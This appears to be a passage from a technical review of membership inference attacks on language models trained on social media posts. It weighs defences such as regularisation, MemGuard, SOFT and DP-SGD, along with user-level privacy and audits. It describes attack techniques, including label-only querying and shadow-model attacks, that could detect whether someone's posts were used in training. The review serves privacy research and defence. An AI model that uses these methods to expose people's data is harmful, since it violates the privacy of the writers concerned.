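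Even a perfect paraphrase gives a writer only limited protection, because a model that may never be trained on the exact words of a post about an addiction still learns from what the post says. In a question-answering test on the Hacker News material, models trained on SAGE's paraphrases scored 45.9, compared with 45.0 for models trained on the originals. Ertan and colleagues built SAGE to show that a company accused of using someone's text could hide the evidence by training on paraphrases. The same rewriting would prevent a user from checking whether a company had honoured a deletion request. If the paraphraser is a commercial service, the developer also has to send it the private posts.

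### Which defences have faced social media text

The evidence on posts is thin, and most of it comes from forums. None of these tests used tweets.

| Defence | Data in these tests | Social media text |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | Images, shopping, hospital records | None |
| Dropout, model stacking | Images, shopping, check-ins, newsgroup messages | Newsgroup messages only |
| Label smoothing | Images | None |
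| Adversarial regularisation | Images, shopping, hospital records | None |
| RelaxLoss | Images, shopping, hospital records | None |
| Privacy regularisation | Emails, Reddit comments | Reddit, without a membership attack |
| SOFT, SAGE | Papers, encyclopedia articles, web pages, Hacker News | Hacker News |

The closest result on tweets is for GAP pruning, which penalised a hate-speech classifier's confidence. Chen and colleagues ran the WBC attack on Reddit posts, but they tested the defences against it only on synthetic lessons.

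### A defence against one attack may fail against the next

MemGuard (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) shows that a defence can defeat the attack it was built for while the model still leaks membership information. It leaves the model unchanged and adds noise to the probabilities returned to the user. The noise is chosen so that an attack model's estimate of membership is near 50%. It never changes which label is most probable, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. In tests on check-ins, hospital records and medical images, attack models did about as well as random guessing.

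The attacker can ignore the probabilities. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) query the model with many altered copies of a record and count how often the label stays the same. Training tends to move a member further from the boundary between labels, so its label is less likely to change when the record is altered. For example, an attacker might swap one word at a time in a hateful tweet and find that 19 of 20 versions keep the label, compared with an average of 14 for similar unseen tweets. MemGuard has no effect on this attack, because it leaves the top label unchanged. The label-only attack worked about as well as attacks that use confidence scores. Salem and colleagues also rule out hiding the probabilities as a defence, because an attacker can often build a copy of the model from its answers and read the probabilities from the copy.

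Methods that change the training are harder to sidestep, but they too have been found to protect less well against stronger attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) re-tested adversarial regularisation with simple thresholds instead of a neural network and found more leakage than Nasr and colleagues had reported. Early stopping protected the models about as well as adversarial regularisation did. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined five defences, including RelaxLoss and HAMP, by adapting the LiRA attack to each one and measuring the leakage of the most vulnerable records instead of the average. It found that earlier evaluations had understated the leakage by about a factor of ten.

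SOFT's own tests show a similar weakness, if its figures can be trusted at all. On scientific papers, the team's strongest combined attack had a TPR of 25.8% at an FPR of 1% without the defence and 3.3% with it. When the attacker also paraphrased each candidate text several times and pooled the scores, the TPR rose to 14.9%, which reversed about half of the reduction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the defence held, because the AUC only rose from 0.568 to 0.595, but the TPR at this low FPR is what matters for accusing anyone.

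Defenders of regularisation reply that a privacy guarantee is of little use if it makes the model too slow to train or too inaccurate to deploy. Zhang and colleagues found that SOFT added 16% to computation, compared with 67% for LoRA with differential privacy at ε = 1. Lomurno and Matteucci's L2 and dropout models took about as long to train as undefended ones. These results are a good argument for using ordinary regularisation by default, particularly on an overfitted model, where it may have no downside. L2 also has stronger evidence behind it than most other defences, since Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that only differential privacy and strong L2 regularisation meaningfully reduced leakage, even for unusual records.

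The argument is weaker as a reason to do without differential privacy. Aerni and colleagues compared the five defences with DP-SGD tuned for accuracy, using so little noise that its formal guarantee was almost meaningless. None of the five balanced privacy and accuracy better than DP-SGD.

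## Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy limits how well any possible membership inference attack can work, which regularisation does not. If training would be about as likely to produce the same model without a particular post, no attack can reliably tell whether that post was in the training data.

### The limit on every attack

Training involves chance, so one dataset can produce many different models. Let *D* be a training set that contains a certain post, and *D*′ the same set without it. A training method *A* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set *S* of possible models,

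Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped, and for every pair of datasets that differ by one post.

To turn this into a limit on attackers, let *S* be all the models on which an attacker would call the post a member. The probability on the left is then the attack's TPR for that post. The probability on the right is its FPR across models trained without the post. Every attack on a private model therefore obeys a rule that Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, also state:

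TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Swapping *D* and *D*′ gives another limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^−ε × (1 − FPR − δ), which is tighter when ε is large. The table uses the lower of the two limits and treats δ as negligible. Together, the limits also cap the AUC at e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 0.731 |
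| 2 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 0.881 |
| 4 | 54.6% | 5.5% | 0.982 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

At ε = 8, the guarantee rules out almost nothing. Even ε = 2 allows the TPR that the neighbour attack achieved, at an FPR of 1%, on the training tweets of a GPT-2 model with no defence. But at ε = 2, a positive result from any attack can multiply the odds of membership by at most about 7.4.

The limit holds even if the attacker knows every other post in the training set and has unlimited computing power. It also covers any later use of the model, including publishing text it generates, as long as that use does not involve the training data again.

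The δ term allows for rare failures. A program that published one randomly chosen post out of *n* would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/*n*, so a developer needs a δ well below that. A common choice is *n*^−1.1, which is about 0.000003 for 100,000 posts.

### One step of DP-SGD

Suppose DP-SGD takes one step in training a model with only two weights. The limit on a gradient's length (*C*) is 1, the noise multiplier (σ) is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1.

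1. The program draws a random batch. Each post has the same small chance of entering it, independently of the others. In this example, the expected batch size is three and the program draws three tweets.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each tweet and shortens any that is longer than *C*.

| Tweet | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Second | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
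| Third | (−0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0) |

3. It adds the clipped gradients, which gives (0.3, 0.4).
4. It adds random noise to each number, with a standard deviation of σ × *C* = 1. If the noise is (0.5, −0.9), the result is (0.8, −0.5).
5. It divides by the expected batch size, which gives (0.27, −0.17), multiplies by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. The first weight falls by 0.027 and the second rises by 0.017.

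Without the first tweet, the sum in step 3 would have been (−0.3, −0.4), which is a distance of 1 from (0.3, 0.4). Clipping prevents any tweet, however unusual, from moving the sum by more than *C*, and noise of about the same size hides the change.

In this example, the noise also pushed the second weight in the wrong direction. With 3,000 tweets in the same proportions, the sum would be (300, 400), and noise of 0.5 or 0.9 would hardly matter, which is why large batches help. A larger batch is also more likely to include each post, so the same guarantee needs a larger σ, though usually not proportionally larger. Larger batches also require more computation at every step.

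### How the privacy budget adds up

Every step reveals a little more about the posts in its batch. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, measure the total with a number called μ. A guarantee of μ means that detecting a post is at least as hard as telling apart draws from two bell curves whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. If a post takes part in *T* steps, the total is

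μ = √*T* / σ

With σ = 10 and 100 steps, μ is 1, and no attack can have a TPR above 9.2% at an FPR of 1%. With 400 steps, μ is 2 and the limit rises to 37%. To train for longer under the same guarantee, a developer has to add more noise at each step.

The formula assumes the attacker knows which steps used the post. Choosing batches at random hides this, so the true guarantee is usually much stronger. Developers calculate it with programs called privacy accountants, which factor in the random sampling and compute the final ε for a chosen δ.

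### Fine-tuning with adapters

DP-SGD adds noise to every trainable weight. With *d* such weights, the noise has a total length of about σ*C*√*d*, while one post's clipped gradient is never longer than *C*. Applying LoRA to the hate-speech classifier reduced *d* from 125 million to 1.5 million, which makes the noise about nine times shorter. Having fewer trainable weights also reduces the computation needed to get a separate gradient for each post. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SOFT, note that private LoRA uses less memory and trains faster than private full fine-tuning but still does not scale to large datasets.

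Early results were encouraging. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) reported that RoBERTa-Large reached 87.8% accuracy with ε = 6.7 on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 90.2% without privacy. The smaller RoBERTa-Base reached 83.5%. Larger versions of GPT-2 also did better on a text-generation task. With ε = 6.8, the smallest scored 38.5 and the largest 43.8, against a non-private baseline of 48.1.

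*On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) cites this study and one by Li and colleagues as evidence that private fine-tuning performs nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning. Li and colleagues' method trains all of a model's weights, so having few trainable weights cannot fully explain the result. A good base model also matters, because it has already learned most of what the task requires.

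But the comparison makes differential privacy look better than it is, because ε = 6.7 allows an attacker a TPR of more than 99% at an FPR of 1%. At ε = 2, where the guarantee meaningfully limits an attacker, the hate-speech classifier lost five to seven points of accuracy.

Differentially private fine-tuning also relies on the pre-training data not being private, because its guarantee covers only the fine-tuning. Public posts could easily have been in the pre-training data, though private messages are unlikely to have been.

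### Why attacks often fail when ε is large

Attacks on models trained with ε of 8 or more often do little better than guessing, although the guarantee allows almost perfect success. Lu and colleagues found this with Llama-3.2-1B at ε = 10, and Mattern and colleagues had already found it on news at the same ε. One explanation is that the guarantee covers a far stronger attacker than any in these tests, one who can watch every noisy update and choose the most exposed post. An outsider sees only the finished model, and an average post is much less exposed than the most exposed one.

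Another explanation is that the attacks are weak. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, ran two attacks on the same private versions of Pythia-1B. One compared the target model with the base model, and the other compared it with a shadow model fine-tuned in the same way on different texts from the same collection. The table shows AUCs for SAMSum, a collection of messenger-style chats. Prefix tuning trains artificial inputs that the model reads before each text.

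| Part trained | Base-model attack, ε = 8 | Shadow-model attack, ε = 8 | Shadow-model attack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Whole model | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Output layer | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

The shadow-model attack almost perfectly separated members from non-members when only the output layer had been trained. An auditor who used only the base-model attack would have concluded that all four models were safe.

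Something else is also raising these scores. At ε = 0.1 (the last column), no attack can have an AUC above about 0.525, yet three of the four are above 0.6. Either the training was less private than stated or the members and non-members differed in some other way. For example, if the shadow model had trained on the non-members, they would have been easier to recognise, as in the Reddit depression experiment. The result for prefix tuning at ε = 8 may therefore not reflect any leakage, but the results of 0.82 and 0.98 probably do, because they are much higher than their counterparts at ε = 0.1.

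Marek and colleagues also conclude that leakage is higher when the fine-tuning text resembles the pre-training data. At ε = 8, the shadow-model attack had an average AUC of 0.78 on such text and 0.73 on other text. This conclusion, if correct, matters for social media because base models have usually seen many public posts. But the difference is small, and it was reversed for models with only the output layer trained (0.70 on similar text and 0.87 on other text). Whether the base model had seen the exact texts made almost no difference.

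Mitchell and colleagues tested how much protection noise gives when it is too weak to guarantee any. They fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on Enron emails using LoRA and σ = 1/256. Over 2,700 steps, the formula gives μ of about 13,000. Even if each email were used in only five steps, μ would be about 570, which still guarantees practically no protection. They inserted each canary into the training data once and attacked the finished model. For all five older kinds of canary, the measured μ stayed below 1.35, the level at which an attack identifies 75% of members at an FPR of 25%.

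The team had also made a new kind of canary by having a language model write Enron-style emails at a high temperature, which makes its word choices more erratic. These canaries read like slightly strange emails, and some did exceed 1.35. An audit with only the older canaries would have passed a model whose guarantee was worthless.

Clipping and a little noise therefore help in the same way as good regularisation, by making current attacks much less effective against most posts. That may be enough for a developer whose training posts are public and harmless, but it does not justify telling members of an addiction forum that nobody can detect their posts in the training data, because that guarantee depends on ε.

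### Protecting a post or protecting a person

So far, *D* and *D*′ have differed by one post, but a person who has written 100 posts needs a guarantee that covers all of them. Removing the posts one at a time takes 100 steps, and each step can change the probability of an outcome by up to a factor of e^ε. The basic group bound for *k* posts is therefore *k*ε. If ε = 2 for one post, it is 200 for 100 posts, and e^200 is an 87-digit number, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

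The failure term also grows, by a factor of (e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 76 million for ten posts at ε = 2. The most active person in the Reddit collection that Kandpal and colleagues used had written 1,921 comments.

The same calculation applies to copied posts, because post-level privacy hides only one copy at a time.

User-level differential privacy changes the definition so that *D* and *D*′ differ by everything one user wrote. Most people would expect this guarantee from a claim that a model protects its users. In practice, a "user" is usually an account, so someone with two accounts gets the guarantee for each separately. The guarantee also does not cover other people's posts that quote or describe the user.

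### Two ways to protect users

A developer can adapt DP-SGD to users in two ways.

In *post sampling*, the developer keeps at most *k* posts from each user and discards the rest. During training, the developer samples posts at random and clips each post's gradient as usual, but adds enough noise to hide *k* posts instead of one.

In *user sampling*, each training step draws random users instead of random posts. For each user, the program averages the gradients of several posts and clips the average to a maximum length of *C*. It then sums the clipped averages and adds noise. One user can therefore change the sum by at most *C*, however many posts they have written.

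User sampling works best when a person's posts are varied. If the gradients of 16 posts point in unrelated directions, their average is only about a quarter as long as a single post's gradient. The developer can then choose a smaller *C*, and so add less noise, without losing much of what the model would learn from the posts.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) made post sampling much more practical by calculating its guarantee exactly. For a fixed δ, general-purpose formulas made ε grow exponentially with the number of posts per user, but the paper's calculation, which is specific to DP-SGD, showed that ε grows almost in proportion to that number. Ganesh and Charles (2025) write in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that earlier work had added orders of magnitude more noise than necessary.

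### Results on forum posts, news and email

Charles and colleagues compared the two methods on a 350-million-parameter model. They fine-tuned it on 136 million questions and answers by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and separately on 708,241 news articles from 8,759 websites. No large test of user-level privacy has used data closer to Reddit's than the Stack Overflow posts. The team first removed both sources from the pre-training data so that overlap would not hide the benefit of fine-tuning.

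Models fine-tuned with either method predicted new text better than the base model in every setting. On Stack Overflow, user sampling was always at least as good as post sampling, and its advantage was largest when ε was small or the developer could use a lot of computation. On news, user sampling was better in many settings but not all. It is unclear whether a small ε, which means strong privacy, favours user sampling on news, because the 2024 paper lists it among the cases that do, while Ganesh and Charles list it among the exceptions.

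The best settings suggest roughly how much of the data a developer can use. For post sampling, the best limit on posts per user was close to the median, about 128 on Stack Overflow and 16 on the news sites. A higher limit kept more text from prolific users but required more noise for everyone. For user sampling at ε = 4, it was better to increase the number of users per step to about 512, with one post from each, before taking a second post from anyone.

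These experiments compare methods fairly, but the stated ε is not a privacy guarantee for the actual models. The team shuffled the data into batches but calculated ε as if they had used independent random draws, and they warn that shuffling can give worse privacy. For the news sites, they also assumed ten times the actual number of sites.

User-level privacy depends heavily on the number of users. With more people in the data, each person has less influence on the model, and the added noise harms the model less. A developer with posts from 2,600 Redditors is in a much worse position than one with posts from 342,477 Stack Overflow users.

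Chua, Ghazi and colleagues tested the same two methods on a smaller scale in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 with LoRA on 240,173 Enron emails from about 18,000 senders. The table gives perplexity on unseen emails (lower is better).

| User-level ε | Post sampling | User sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.3 | 35.1 |
| 1 | 33.5 | 33.4 |
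| 3 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| No privacy, up to ten emails per sender | 19.5 | 18.6 |

The choice of method hardly mattered here, but even at ε = 8, the private models predicted emails far worse than the ordinary ones. Half of the senders had written no more than two emails, while one had written 5,049, so averaging a typical sender's text had little benefit.

The choice of emails made some difference. Post sampling worked better with each sender's longest emails than with random ones. User sampling worked best with random passages drawn from all of a sender's emails joined together. In a separate test on book summaries, larger batches generally helped both methods.

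Chua and colleagues also examined a method that should, in theory, be close to ideal. It adds less noise when different users' gradients are similar. In their tests, it would have outperformed ordinary user sampling only if the gradients were within about a tenth of *C* of one another. They were about *C* apart, so the users' writing was too varied for the method to help.

### What the latest models add

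Newer tests suggest that noise can increase the computation needed for training as well as reduce accuracy. In Mitchell and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 3, training with clipping but no noise needed about 1,200 steps to match the quality of ordinary fine-tuning. Adding very weak noise raised that to 2,700, with about 880 emails per step. With stronger noise, training would take longer or produce a worse model.

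Xue, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models*, used data closer to sensitive social media posts. They used language models to turn about 11,000 descriptions of personal problems from two Chinese counselling websites into 5,700 invented counselling sessions. They then fine-tuned a chatbot with LoRA across several simulated institutions, each of which clipped its model update and added noise before sharing it.

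Membership attacks were less successful against the private versions, but lowering ε from 3 to 1 did not consistently reduce their success further. The chatbot remained competitive with other counselling models. The paper's formula for the noise has no term for the number of training rounds, so the stated ε appears to cover a single round, and the total over all rounds would be larger.

### Using attacks to check a guarantee

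Because differential privacy limits every attack, a successful attack can prove that a claimed guarantee is false. Rearranging the limit on TPR gives

ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

Suppose a developer claims ε = 2. An auditor plants 1,000 canary posts in the training data and keeps 1,000 similar ones out. An attack on the finished model flags 120 of the planted canaries and 10 of the others. Since ln(0.12/0.01) is about 2.5, which is more than 2, the claim looks false.

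The auditor still has to allow for chance. *SnapAudit* (2025) describes the standard method, which uses the lowest TPR and the highest FPR that are reasonably consistent with the results. With 95% confidence for each, these are about 10.3% and 1.7%, so the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 1.8, which doesn't contradict the claim. With ten times as many canaries and the same observed rates, the lower bound would be about 2.3, which would contradict it.

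A low audit result does not prove that a privacy guarantee is true. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) audited GPT-2 models fine-tuned on Enron emails with stated guarantees of ε = 4 and ε = 8. The audits mostly showed ε above 1 for full fine-tuning, but not always for LoRA. The gap between the audited and stated values could mean that the models were more private than guaranteed or that the attack missed some of the leakage.

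Cebere and colleagues built a test that can locate mistakes in the code, which an attack cannot do. The test runs a program once and saves the output of every step that adds noise. It then removes one record from the data and reruns the program with the same random numbers, feeding in the saved outputs. Any later calculation that still changes must be using private data without protection. The test also measures how much the input to each noise step changed. In DP-SGD, removing one post should never move the clipped sum by more than *C*. If it does, the program is adding too little noise for the ε it reports.

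An audit of 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, which many developers use for DP-SGD, found 13 privacy violations. The causes included wrong limits on how much one record could change a result and steps that improperly depended on private data. The audit method requires access to the code, so it is suited to developers and official auditors. Users checking a company's claim from outside still have to rely on attacks.
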